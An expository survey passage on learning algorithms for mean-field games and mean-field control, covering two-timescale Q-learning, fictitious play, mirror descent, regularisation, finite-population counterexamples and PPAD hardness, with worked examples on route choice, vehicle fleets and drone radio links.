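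In a test problem from Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2020), *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, agents steer along a line while noise pushes them around. Apart from the cost of steering, an agent at $x$ pays

$$0.25\,(x-1.5m)^2 + 0.5\,(x-0.6)^2 + 5m^2$$

where $m$ is the population's average position. No agent can change $m$, so the last term does not affect anyone's choices. At equilibrium the average position is 0.8, and the planner would hold it at 0.054. Including steering and noise, the long-run cost per unit of time is 3.32 at the equilibrium and 0.22 at the optimum, a ratio of about 15.

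Both models are test cases for a learning algorithm, with parameters that clearly separate the two solutions. They prove that the ratio can be large in dynamic models but do not show how large it is in real traffic or robot teams.

### One algorithm with two learning rates

The algorithm of Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière keeps an ordinary Q-table for one agent and an estimate $\mu$ of the population's long-run distribution. It builds the estimate from the states that this one agent visits, so it never has to observe the population. When the agent takes action $A$ in state $X$, pays $f$ and arrives in $X'$, the updates are in essence

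$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \rho^{\mu}\big(\delta(X') - \mu\big)$$

$$Q(X,A) \leftarrow Q(X,A) + \rho^{Q}\big(f + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(X',a') - Q(X,A)\big)$$

where $\delta(X')$ is the distribution with all its mass on $X'$.

If $\rho^{\mu}$ is much smaller than $\rho^{Q}$, the distribution barely moves while the table converges to the best response against it. The distribution then drifts towards the one produced by this response, and the process stops at an equilibrium. If $\rho^{Q}$ is much smaller than $\rho^{\mu}$, the distribution adjusts quickly to the current policy. The table then evaluates a policy against the distribution that policy generates, as a planner would.

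For the problem with the average position, Angiuli and colleagues decreased the learning rates as $1/(1+k)^{\omega}$, where $k$ counts visits to a table entry for $Q$ and training episodes for $\mu$. After 80,000 episodes, the learned solution was approximately the game's with exponents of 0.55 for $Q$ and 0.85 for $\mu$, and approximately the planner's with 0.65 for $Q$ and 0.15 for $\mu$.

This explanation is incomplete, however. Both updates are at rest only if $\mu$ is the distribution that the table's policy produces and the table satisfies the Bellman equation for that fixed $\mu$. These are the conditions for an equilibrium of the game, and they don't depend on the learning rates. An and colleagues conclude that the ratio of the rates determines which of several rest points the iteration reaches. They illustrate this with an artificial pair of equations that has two stable rest points.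 One variable moves a thousand times faster than the other, and switching which variable is faster changes the rest point reached.

In the two-state example, state 0 is better for each agent whatever $\mu$ is, so the game's solution is the only rest point. With a single distribution, no ratio of learning rates can make the planner's solution a rest point. The average-position problem also has only one game equilibrium, so its planner-like result needs another explanation. With an exponent of 0.15, the learning rate for $\mu$ is still 0.18 after 80,000 episodes, so the agent's current state makes up 18 per cent of the estimated distribution. The agent's objective therefore includes part of its own effect on the average, which may be why the test result was near the planner's solution.

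The 2023 paper by Angiuli and colleagues fixes the method by keeping one distribution for each state-action pair. The distribution for $(s,a)$ is the one that would result if everyone in state $s$ took action $a$ and otherwise followed the current policy. The entry $Q(s,a)$ then includes the effect of a change by the whole population, which replaces the derivative in the marginal-effect correction. The two tables below are for the two-state example, with entries given as costs and $\gamma = 0.5$.

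| | Stay in 0 | Move from 0 | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 9.91 | 10.40 | 11.40 | 10.91 |
| Planner | 3.05 | 1.09 | 2.09 | 4.05 |

In the planner's table, staying in state 0 has a higher cost than leaving because half of the population would be in state 0 if everyone there stayed. The learned tables matched these values to within 0.003.

The convergence proof for the planner's version requires $\rho^Q/\rho^\mu$ to go to zero. It also limits how strongly the population can affect transitions. With two states and a failure probability of 0.01, the Lipschitz constant must be below 0.02. The proof also assumes a unique best policy that picks one action in each state. The two-route problem and the two-zone fleet both violate this assumption, since their optimum requires agents in the same position to act differently. The method also needs a simulator that can respond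 to several hypothetical distributions at once, one for each state-action pair.

An and colleagues prove that learning with constant learning rates converges towards the set of rest points, with a remaining error proportional to $\rho^Q$. They assume that under every policy, more than half of the probability of an agent's next state is independent of its current state. This assumption fails when agents can choose to stay where they are.

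Later work extends the scheme. *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics* (2021) covers finite horizons and identifies choosing the rates as the main challenge in applications. *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* (2025) treats continuous spaces, but for the planner's case it assumes that actor-critic training has a unique stable rest point. *Analysis of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Control Games* (2024) uses three rates for large groups that cooperate internally and compete with one another.

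### Game solvers on cooperative tasks

A team can use a solver for mean-field games to find its optimum if the designer adjusts the rewards. With the agents' own rewards, the solver finds the equilibrium, and only special cases such as linear local congestion have a bound on how far it falls short of the team optimum. To adjust the rewards, the designer needs to know how rewards and transitions change with the population distribution, as with policy gradients. This requires a model or experiments that deliberately shift the population.

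When the team reward is concave and transitions do not depend on the population, a policy's loss compared with the team optimum is, by the inequality above, at most its exploitability in the adjusted game. If 60 per cent of the drivers take the first route, the adjusted costs of the two routes are 1.2 and 1 hours, with an average of 1.12. A driver could reduce this to 1 by always taking the second route, so the exploitability is 0.12 hours, while the true loss is 0.01 hours. The designer can calculate the bound without knowing the optimum, which makes it useful for checking a neural network's policy.

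The test fails when the team reward is not concave, as in the drones' choice of radio link. A designer can run the solver from several starting policies and keep the result with the highest average reward, but even many runs cannot prove that there is no better solution.

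## Fixed-point iteration, fictitious play and mirror descent

After adjusting the rewards, a designer still needs to find the equilibrium. The standard methods alternate between computing the distribution that a policy produces and computing a better policy against a distribution. They differ in what information they keep from earlier rounds and how much they change the policy in each round.

The two-route problem is small enough to work through by hand. Including the delay they cause others, each driver adds $2x$ hours of travel time on the first route when a share $x$ of the drivers uses it, and 1 hour on the second. The solution is $x = 1/2$.

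### Three runs on two routes

Fixed-point iteration has two steps:

1. Compute a best response to the latest distribution.
2. Compute the distribution that results when everyone follows it, and go back to step 1.

If all drivers choose the first route on day 1, it takes 2 hours, so on day 2 they all switch. The first route is now empty and takes no time, so on day 3 they all return. The population jumps between $x = 1$ and $x = 0$ forever. Starting at the solution, $x = 1/2$, does not help. Both routes then take equally long, and a program that picks one best action for everybody sends all the drivers the same way.

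Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed for ordinary games in 1951, answers the average of the past instead of the latest day:

1. Compute a best response to the average of all past distributions.
2. Compute the distribution that this response produces.
3. Add it to the average, with the same weight as every earlier one.

After day 1 the average is 1, so everyone takes the second route on day 2 and the average falls to 1/2, where the two routes' costs are equal. If drivers break ties in favour of the first route, the next averages are 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and 1/2. After day $k$ the average differs from the equilibrium value of 1/2 by $1/(2k)$ if $k$ is odd and equals it if $k$ is even.

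Online mirror descent never computes a best response. It adds up values from past rounds:

1. Compute the distribution that the current policy produces.
2. Compute the Q-function of the current policy against that distribution.
3. Add $\eta$ times this Q-function to a running total $\bar Q$.
4. Choose actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\bar Q(s,a)/\tau)$, and go back to step 1.

The rule in step 4 is a softmax with temperature $\tau$. Only the ratio $\eta/\tau$ matters here, so let $\tau = 1$. Suppose 90 per cent of drivers start on the first route, which then takes 1.8 hours. With $\eta = 1$, the two routes get weights $0.9\,e^{-1.8}$ and $0.1\,e^{-1}$, and the share on the first route falls to 0.80.

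| Day | Fixed-point iteration | Fictitious play (average) | Mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1 | 3/5 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.53 |

Under fictitious play, as under fixed-point iteration, everyone takes one route one day and the other route the next, but the average traffic converges. A team that trained this way and then deployed its last best response would have a one-hour trip, while the averaged policy gives the optimal 45-minute trip.

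With several states, the averaged policy has to weight each past policy in each state by the share of agents that were there. Suppose 90 per cent of the fleet is in zone A at some step in one round and all of it leaves, while in another round 10 per cent is there at that step and all of it stays. The averaged policy makes a vehicle in A leave with probability 0.9, not 0.5. Guo and Laurière point out that this policy need not reproduce the averaged distributions if transitions depend on the population.

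Mirror descent has a step size $\eta$ to tune. Near the solution, each round multiplies the gap $x - 1/2$ by about $1 - \eta/2$, so the gap halves at $\eta = 1$ and nearly vanishes in one round at $\eta = 2$. In this game the method converges from every starting point if $\eta < 4$. At $\eta = 6$, $x$ ends up alternating between 0.93 and 0.07, which is hardly better than fixed-point iteration. The threshold depends on the units of cost, and is 1/15 when costs are in minutes.

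### Why plain iteration needs a contraction

Guo and Laurière give the classical condition under which fixed-point iteration works. Each distribution must have a unique best response, and that response may change by at most $L_{BR}$ per unit change in the distribution. The distributions that a policy produces over $T$ steps change by at most

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{T} \big(L_P + |\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\big)^k$$

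per unit change in the policy. If $L \cdot L_{BR} < 1$, there is exactly one equilibrium, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most $L \cdot L_{BR}$. The rate is geometric, it holds for real rounds and not only in continuous time, and the dynamics may depend on the distribution.

Hardly any game with finitely many actions satisfies this condition. For the two-zone fleet over ten steps, $L$ is about 1.4 million, so $L_{BR}$ would have to be below $7 \times 10^{-7}$. A best response that picks one action per state can take only finitely many values, so it is either constant or has jumps. The condition therefore covers only games in which the best action never changes, and those need no iteration. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, credit Cui and Koeppl with the corresponding theorem for finite games.

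Damping is one way to reduce the jumps. The solver keeps a running distribution and moves it only a fraction $\delta$ of the way towards each new response. With $\delta = 0.1$, the two-route game ends up alternating between 0.526 and 0.474. The gap between these values shrinks with $\delta$ but stays positive for any fixed $\delta$. Fictitious play is the same scheme with $\delta = 1/k$ in round $k$, so the gap shrinks to zero.

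Another way is to smooth the response with a softmax. At temperature $\tau$, the share that answers $x$ by taking the first route is

$$B(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(2x-1)/\tau}}$$

The slope of the iterated map lies between $-1/(2\tau)$ and 0, so plain iteration is a contraction if $\tau > 1/2$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the slope at the solution is $-5$ and the iteration oscillates again, but damping with $\delta < 1/3$ makes it converge. Guo and Laurière prove a general convergence result for damped iteration, but in this game it guarantees convergence only for $\delta < 1/18$.

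Damping works here because drivers respond to crowding by leaving. If agents instead join a crowd more than proportionally, a smaller step in the same direction still moves the population away from the equilibrium. Guo and Laurière show this for a two-action game with herding rewards, where no positive $\delta$ stabilises the even split.

### The bias from entropy regularisation

The softmax is also an optimal policy under entropy regularisation, which adds to each agent's reward $\tau$ times the entropy of its action probabilities, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\ln\pi(a|s)$. The entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely. With this term, each agent's best response is unique and is a softmax of its values, so it changes smoothly with the population distribution.

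Regularisation changes the game, which moves the equilibrium. This shift does not appear in the two-route game because its solution is already an even split. If the second route instead takes 1.5 hours, the optimum is $x = 0.75$. At $\tau = 0.6$, which is high enough for plain iteration to converge, the regularised equilibrium is 0.61. The average trip is then 0.019 hours longer than necessary, or a little over a minute. At $\tau = 0.1$ the equilibrium is 0.71 and the excess is about seven seconds, but plain iteration oscillates.

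In a cooperative problem, this loss has a simple bound if the team reward is concave and the dynamics do not depend on the distribution. With adjusted rewards, the regularised equilibrium then maximises the team's reward plus $\tau$ times the agents' average entropy. Entropy lies between 0 and $\ln|\mathcal{A}|$, so the team loses at most $\tau\ln|\mathcal{A}|$ per step. In the example at $\tau = 0.6$, the bound is 0.42 hours, far above the actual loss.

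The amount of regularisation a proof needs depends on the problem. Akbaş and colleagues report that, for finite horizons, the available condition requires stronger regularisation as the horizon grows. They cite Yardim and colleagues, who note that such guarantees need enough regularisation to bias the computed equilibrium. This bias disappears as the temperature goes to zero, but the guarantee is then lost.

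Their own theorem covers agents that maximise the long-run average reward per step, with dynamics that may depend on the population. This setting lacks the discount factor $\gamma$, which helps make the equations contract in discounted problems. They rely instead on a minorisation condition, under which an agent's next state comes from one fixed distribution with some fixed probability $\beta$, whatever its state, its action and the population. If the transitions' Lipschitz constant is below $\beta$ and the temperature is above an explicit threshold, fixed-point iteration converges geometrically to the regularised equilibrium, and the population distribution at that equilibrium is unique.

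In the earlier two-state example, where an agent ends up in the wrong state with probability 0.01, $\beta$ is only 0.02. For vehicles that choose with certainty whether to stay or move, $\beta$ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Akbaş and colleagues also replace the exact calculation with learning. With the population held fixed, soft Q-learning estimates the regularised Q-function from simulated transitions, with a mean-square error that falls in inverse proportion to the number of iterations. The solver then estimates the next population from fresh samples. If every round uses the same number of samples, the final error stops falling at the order of one over the square root of that number. Reducing it further requires more samples in successive rounds. The method also needs a simulator that can generate transitions at any population distribution.

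### What fictitious play needs

Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, prove that the exploitability of the averaged policy falls like $1/t$. They assume monotone rewards and dynamics that ignore the population, and they treat time $t$ as continuous, so the average moves smoothly instead of in rounds. Monotonicity means that for any two sets of state-action shares $\nu$ and $\nu'$,

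$$\sum_{s,a} \big(r(s,a,\nu) - r(s,a,\nu')\big)\big(\nu(s,a) - \nu'(s,a)\big) \le 0$$

so that rewards fall, on balance, where the population has grown. For the two routes the sum is $-2(x-x')^2$.

The argument is short enough to follow in full. Let $\bar\nu$ be the average sequence of shares and $\nu^{BR}$ the one that a best response produces. Because the dynamics are fixed, an agent's total reward is a plain sum of rewards times shares, and the exploitability is

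$$E = r(\bar\nu)\cdot(\nu^{BR} - \bar\nu)$$

In continuous time the average moves according to $\dot{\bar\nu} = (\nu^{BR} - \bar\nu)/t$, where the dot marks a rate of change. Differentiating $E$ gives

$$\dot E = t\,\dot r\cdot\dot{\bar\nu} - \frac{E}{t}$$

The change in $\nu^{BR}$ contributes nothing to $\dot E$ because $\nu^{BR}$ already maximises the reward. Monotonicity gives $\dot r\cdot\dot{\bar\nu} \le 0$, so $\dot E \le -E/t$. Therefore $tE$ never rises, and $E$ falls at least as fast as $1/t$.

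Without monotonicity, the average could move towards a crowd and raise the reward for joining it, which would make the product $\dot r\cdot\dot{\bar\nu}$ positive. If the dynamics depended on the population, a mixture of two achievable sequences might not be achievable, and the reward would no longer be a plain sum. In discrete rounds the average overshoots, as it did from 1/2 to 2/3, and every overshoot adds an error that the continuous-time argument leaves out. Perrin and colleagues conjecture a convergence rate of $k^{-1/2}$ after $k$ rounds. They also extend the method to common noise by letting policies and distributions depend on the sequence of shocks. *Finite mean field games* (2018) analyses the discrete version for finitely many states, with monotone and Lipschitz costs.

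In a cooperative problem, the adjusted rewards are the derivative of the team reward $R$, so they satisfy the inequality above exactly when $R$ is concave. Concavity also makes the equilibrium the team optimum.

It also gives a rate for real rounds. Guo and Laurière note that in potential games fictitious play is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a classical optimisation method that replaces the objective by its tangent, finds the best point for the tangent and moves part of the way there. Let $h_k$ be the team's loss after $k$ rounds and let $C$ bound the curvature of $R$. Moving a fraction $1/(k+1)$ of the way to the best response gains at least that fraction of the exploitability, minus $C/(2(k+1)^2)$ for curvature. The exploitability is at least $h_k$, so

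$$h_{k+1} \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k+1}\Big)h_k + \frac{C}{2(k+1)^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad h_k \le \frac{C\,(1+\ln k)}{2k}$$

For the two routes, $C = 2$, so the bound after 101 rounds is 0.056 hours, while the actual loss is 0.00002 hours. The two-zone fleet's reward has a corner at 0.7, so $C$ is infinite and the bound does not apply.

### A potential without concavity

*Learning in Mean Field Games: the Fictitious Play* (Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo, 2015) gave the first proof that fictitious play converges in mean-field games. Its motivating example is commuters who forecast the traffic each day and correct the forecast afterwards. Agents control their movement through continuous space, and their costs derive from a potential. Under these assumptions, every limit point of fictitious play is an equilibrium. If the costs are also monotone, the equilibrium is unique and the whole sequence converges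 to it. The theorem covers discrete rounds of play but gives no convergence rate.

In the proof the potential almost decreases. In round $n$ it changes by at most

$$-\frac{a_n}{Cn} + \frac{C}{n^2}$$

where $a_n$ measures how far the new best response is from the average and $C$ is a constant. The two-route game has such rises too: going from 1/2 to 2/3 lengthens the average trip from 0.75 to 0.78 hours. But the terms $C/n^2$ have a finite sum and the terms $1/n$ do not. If $a_n$ stayed above some positive number, the potential would fall without limit, which is impossible.

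In Meynard's version, the agents average their controls (the steering itself) instead of the resulting distributions. If the drones flew left at full speed in one round and right in the next, averaging the distributions would put half of them on each side, while averaging the controls would have every drone hover in the middle.

Averaging only makes sense if the middle is no worse than the two sides, so Meynard requires each agent's cost to be convex in its own position and steering. This rules out an obstacle between two good paths, and a choice between two roads, which has no middle. But the cost may combine an agent's own steering with everyone else's in any smooth way, and the method allows common noise without assuming monotonicity. With common noise, the limit points are equilibria only in a weak sense, in which the population's behaviour may carry extra randomness beyond the shared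 shocks. The step sizes must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, as with $1/n$.

In the same paper's result on gradient descent, the method can end at an equilibrium that is not the planner's optimum. This is less surprising after seeing fictitious play, because both procedures lower the same potential and either can stop at a bad stationary point. In fictitious play, every agent computes a full best response and the population moves a fraction of the way toward it, while gradient descent moves every agent a little in the best local direction. The proof for gradient descent excludes common noise and requires some independent noise in each agent's movement.

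The iterative methods share this weakness. When fewer than a third of the drones start on the new radio link, fixed-point iteration, fictitious play and mirror descent all converge to every drone using the old link, which is not optimal. Fixed-point iteration gets there in one round, and the other two take longer.

### What mirror descent needs

Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* that online mirror descent converges in continuous time if rewards are strictly monotone and the dynamics do not depend on the population distribution. Their result allows several interacting populations but gives no convergence rate. Guo and Laurière add that the discrete-time version needs its own analysis, with conditions on the step size.

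The proof follows a distance $H$ between the equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ and the current one. With the usual softmax it is the relative entropy

$$H = \sum_{t,s} \mu^*_t(s) \sum_a \pi^*_t(a|s)\ln\frac{\pi^*_t(a|s)}{\pi_t(a|s)}$$

where $\mu^*$ is the equilibrium distribution. The rate of change of $H$ is the sum of two terms. One is the reward that the current policy earns in the equilibrium crowd minus what $\pi^*$ earns there, which is never positive. The other is the monotonicity sum from above, taken between the current population and the equilibrium.

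In the two-route example, the first of these terms is zero because both routes take an hour at equilibrium. The decrease in $H$ therefore comes entirely from monotonicity, at rate $\frac{1}{2}(1-2x)^2$.

Rock-paper-scissors between randomly paired agents shows why the theorem requires a strict inequality. The monotonicity sum is exactly zero for any two populations, and every action earns zero against an even mix. In continuous time, $H$ therefore never changes and the population circles the equilibrium forever. With discrete steps, it spirals outwards. Fictitious play needs only the weak inequality, and its average converges in this game.

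Cooperative problems cannot produce such a cycle in continuous time, because all the adjusted rewards derive from one function. If the dynamics ignore the distribution and $\tau = 1$, the team's total reward rises at the rate

$$\sum_{t,s} \mu_t(s)\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_t(\cdot|s)}\,Q_t(s,a)$$

that is, the variance of the Q-values over the actions an agent might take, averaged over the agents and added up over the steps. It stops rising only when all the actions in use are equally good. This needs no concavity, and the stopping point need not be the optimum.

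Mirror descent uses the same softmax as entropy regularisation without keeping the bias that regularisation introduces. After $k$ rounds with $\eta = 1$, the running total of Q-functions is $k$ times their average, so the policy is a softmax of that average at temperature $\tau/k$, which falls automatically as $k$ grows.

| Method and source | Main assumptions | Rate | Real rounds? | May dynamics depend on the distribution? |
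|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point iteration (Guo and Laurière) | Unique best responses that barely react to the distribution | Geometric | Yes | Yes |
| Regularised iteration, average reward (Akbaş and colleagues) | Minorisation, high temperature | Geometric, to a biased equilibrium | Yes | Yes, weakly |
| Fictitious play (Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo) | Potential; monotone for full convergence | None | Yes | No |
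| Fictitious play (Perrin and colleagues) | Monotone | $1/t$ | No | No |
| Fictitious play as Frank–Wolfe | Concave, smooth team reward | $(\ln k)/k$ | Yes | No |
| Fictitious play on controls (Meynard) | Potential; convex individual costs | None | Yes | No |
| Mirror descent (Perolat and colleagues) | Strictly monotone | None | No | No |

The fastest rates, which are geometric, require assumptions that either give agents little to respond to or deliberately smooth their responses. Most cooperative tasks with real congestion fall under the other rows, which require transition dynamics that do not depend on the population distribution. None of the rows covers traffic in which crowding slows vehicles down rather than only lowering their reward.

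### Policies that take the distribution as input

The equilibrium policies so far are computed for one starting distribution of the population. If the population starts from a different distribution, or a common shock such as a bridge closure shifts it, the precomputed policy may no longer be a best response.

*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (Wu, Lauriere and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy whose inputs are the time step, the agent's state and the current distribution. The goal is one policy that is an equilibrium from every starting distribution. A neural network approximates the Q-function.

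Mirror descent then runs into a practical problem, because it needs the sum of all past Q-functions and nobody can add up neural networks without storing and evaluating every one. The authors avoid the sum with an identity. The softmax of the total through round $k$ equals

$$\pi^k(a|s) \propto \pi^{k-1}(a|s)\,\exp\big(Q^k(s,a)/\tau\big)$$

The previous policy already contains everything the earlier Q-functions contributed, so a single network can learn $Q^k + \tau\ln\pi^{k-1}$, whose softmax is the new policy. In the example above, this update took the drivers from 0.90 to 0.80. Munchausen reinforcement learning had already used a related trick for single agents.

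In each round, Wu and colleagues simulate the population from a range of starting distributions and mix the data, so that the network does not forget one distribution while learning another. They can discard the data after each round because the previous policy summarizes what was learned in earlier rounds. Under common noise, they also give the network the whole history of shocks. With one yes-or-no shock per step, there are about a million possible histories after 20 steps, which is too many for a table but not for a network.

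Their convergence argument is the one by Perolat and colleagues, with monotonicity assumed for each value of the shock. It also assumes exact Q-functions, so it does not cover the network's errors.

### Equilibrium as a minimum

An alternative is to write down a function that is zero at an equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and minimise it. Guo and Laurière present such a formulation, Mean-Field Occupation Measure Optimization (MF-OMO). Its variables are the state-action shares $\nu$, a value for every state and time, and a slack $z(s,a)$ for every state, action and time. The slack is the amount by which an action falls short of the best one. The function adds up three penalties:

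1. a penalty if the shares do not follow from the dynamics,
2. a penalty if the values and slacks do not satisfy the Bellman equation, and
3. the sum of $\nu(s,a)\,z(s,a)$, which is positive when agents use an action that falls short.

With 60 per cent of drivers on the first route, the adjusted costs are 1.2 and 1, so the slacks are 0.2 and 0. The other two penalties are zero, so the function equals $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ hours, which is the exploitability computed earlier. Any policy with exploitability $\epsilon$ yields a point where the function is at most $\epsilon$.

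The equivalence holds without contraction or monotonicity, and the dynamics may depend on the distribution. However, the function is usually not convex, so a descent method can get stuck at a point that is not an equilibrium. For smooth rewards and dynamics, Guo and Laurière prove that projected gradient descent drives the exploitability to zero if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and uses a small enough step. If that equilibrium is isolated, the method converges to it.

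A team that is close to an equilibrium may be close to a bad one. In the radio-link game, the equilibrium with a third of the drones on the new link is the worst possible outcome. The three iterative methods move away from it, but a method that minimises exploitability can converge to it. Between shares of 1/6 and 2/3, exploitability falls as the share of drones on the new link approaches 1/3. Descent on exploitability alone from a share of 0.6 therefore ends at the worst equilibrium, while mirror descent from the same start reaches the optimum.

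The formulation is more useful for finding several equilibria and comparing their average rewards. If the rewards are linear in the shares and the dynamics don't depend on the population, a solver can list all the equilibria. It guesses which actions agents use in each state at each step and solves a linear program for each guess. The radio-link game has three possible guesses (old link, new link, both), which yield its three equilibria. But with two states, two actions and ten steps, there are up to $2^{40}$ guesses, about a trillion.

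## Counterexamples and hardness proofs

The guarantees for equilibrium methods rely on conditions such as monotonicity, and the $1/\sqrt{N}$ proofs for control require a weak response to the population. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, study games without such conditions. They construct one whose mean-field equilibrium is a bad policy for any realistic number of agents, and prove that finding a mean-field equilibrium can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game. Both results concern games and carry over only partly to a planner.

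### A game that tips to one side

Every agent in the game is on the left or the right, with probability one half each at the start. A round has two steps. In the first, the agent chooses A or B. In the second, it collects a reward and then goes to the left with a probability that depends only on the share $x$ of the population currently on the left:

$$q(x) = \tfrac12 + 8\,(x - \tfrac12), \quad \text{cut off at 0 and 1}$$

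Between the two steps, four extra states record each agent's side and choice, so the game has six states. No agent's choice affects where any agent goes.

In an infinite population, half of the agents start on the left, and the split stays even because $q(1/2) = 1/2$. A finite population starts with a small random imbalance, and each round multiplies it by eight. The table shows the share on the left when the initial imbalance is one standard deviation. It omits later random draws, whose effect is small compared with the amplified imbalance.

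| Round | Limit | 10,000 agents | 1 million | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.5005 | 0.5000005 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.504 | 0.500004 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.532 | 0.50003 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.756 | 0.5003 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.502 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.516 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.631 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reward for choosing A is the share of the population on the agent's own side, divided by the larger of the two shares. The reward for B is the other side's share, divided by the same number. A is therefore better when the agent's own side is larger, and B is better when it is smaller. At an even split both rewards are 1, so agents have no reason to prefer either choice. Yardim and colleagues add two small terms to make the equilibrium unique. One rewards the less popular choice, so at equilibrium exactly half of the agents choose A.

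Once a finite population has gathered on one side, choosing A gives a reward of 1 and choosing B gives 0. Agents that follow the equilibrium policy still choose between them with equal probability, so they earn 0.5 per round on average. Ignoring the two small terms, such an agent in a population of a million earns about 27 over 100 steps (50 rounds), compared with 50 in the mean-field limit. An agent that always chooses A earns nearly 50, so the exploitability is about 23.

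### How many agents are enough

Yardim and colleagues show that, for any horizon of $H$ steps, either the number of agents $N$ is at least of order $2^H$ or the exploitability of the limit's policy is at least of order $H$. Avoiding exploitability of that order therefore takes about a million agents in an episode of 20 steps and about $10^{30}$ in one of 100 steps. They add that, in a variant of the game, the base 2 can be replaced by any number below the Lipschitz constant of the transitions.

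The constants in the proof are weak. For a million agents, the proof guarantees positive exploitability only beyond about 115 steps, because it allows about 28 rounds for the population to gather on one side. The table shows this typically takes four or five rounds.

Their upper bound has the same exponential in it. If one step can enlarge the difference between two population distributions by at most a factor $L$, the exploitability is at most of order

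$$\frac{H^2\,(1-L^H)}{(1-L)\,\sqrt{N}}$$

and of order $H^3/\sqrt{N}$ when $L = 1$. For $L$ below 1 the horizon enters only through $H^2$. For $L$ above 1 the bound grows like $L^H$, and the six-state game proves that no better analysis can remove this growth for all Lipschitz games.

Transitions that don't depend on the population always have $L \le 1$, which is why so many theorems assume them, including Guo and Laurière's own finite-population theorem. Under this assumption, the other agents' states are independent of one another and a deviating agent moves exactly as it would in the limit, so the only remaining error is in the rewards. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) instead keeps population-dependent transitions, and its error bound grows with their sensitivity to each population. Both results are consistent with the lower bound.

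The counterexample is also a worst case, because the even split is unstable. An infinite population that started with 50.05 per cent on the left would also tip to one side, in the same five rounds as the million agents. The limit's equations are therefore accurate here when restarted from the observed distribution, but a policy computed once from the idealised start fails. Yardim and colleagues remark that the finite game has a simple fixed policy whose exploitability per step is only of order $(\log N)/H$. In this game, that policy is to choose A every time.

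### Stationary equilibria

Many papers look for a stationary equilibrium, in which everyone keeps one policy and the population distribution it produces never changes. If the population update never enlarges differences between distributions, this equilibrium has exploitability of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt{N}$ among $N$ agents.

Without that condition, Yardim and colleagues prove that the exploitability can be at least of order

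$$N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$$

for any $\gamma$ above $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. With a million agents this is 0.12 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.82 at $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with 0.001 for $1/\sqrt{N}$, all up to constants. Halving it takes 96 times as many agents at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $6 \times 10^{20}$ times as many at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The game is a variant of the first in which agents tend to leave the crowded side. The even split is then the only stable distribution, but a finite population overshoots it by more each round, until all agents switch sides every round. The proof shows that the imbalance at least doubles per round, so it takes about $\log_2\sqrt{N}$ rounds to reach order 1. Each round lasts two steps, so by then discounting has reduced the weight of the remaining rewards to $\gamma^{2\log_2\sqrt{N}}$, which is the bound above.

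In the proof, the weight of the reward for the less popular choice shrinks exponentially with $N$, so strictly speaking, each population size has a different game. A fixed small weight should also work, because the other agents split evenly between A and B and this reward therefore favours neither choice for a deviating agent.

The limit game may also lack equilibria that finite games have. *Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019) gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which some equilibria of the $N$-player game do not converge to any equilibrium of the limit. Finite groups can sustain cooperation by punishing whoever defects. In an infinite population, a single defection does not change the distribution, so players whose policies respond only to the distribution cannot punish it.

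### What PPAD-completeness means

Suppose a building has one-way corridors, and every room has at most one way in and one way out. If you start in a room with a way out but no way in and keep walking, you can never return to a room you have visited, because that room would need an extra way in. You must therefore end in a room with no way out, which you can recognise on arrival. But if a short program describes a building with $2^{100}$ rooms, walking there could take longer than the age of the universe, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every building.

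PPAD is the class of search problems that a fast program can translate into the End-of-the-Line problem. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it, so a fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Ghosh and Hollender (2024), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, explain why such problems are not called NP-hard. An equilibrium always exists and is easy to check, and a search problem with both properties cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which researchers believe is false. PPAD-completeness remains the standard evidence of hardness in game theory, and Anagnostides, Golowich and Daskalakis (2026) use it for another kind of equilibrium in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated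 Equilibria*.

Yardim and colleagues prove three results of this type, all for a solver that knows the game exactly.

| PPAD-complete problem | Restrictions under which it is still hard | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Find a stable distribution for a given policy | Lipschitz transitions built from arithmetic, minimum and maximum | A fixed constant divided by the number of states |
| Find an equilibrium over a finite horizon | Two steps; transitions ignore the population | A fixed constant divided by the number of states |
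| Find an equilibrium with linear rewards | Two steps; transitions ignore the population | Part of the problem's input |

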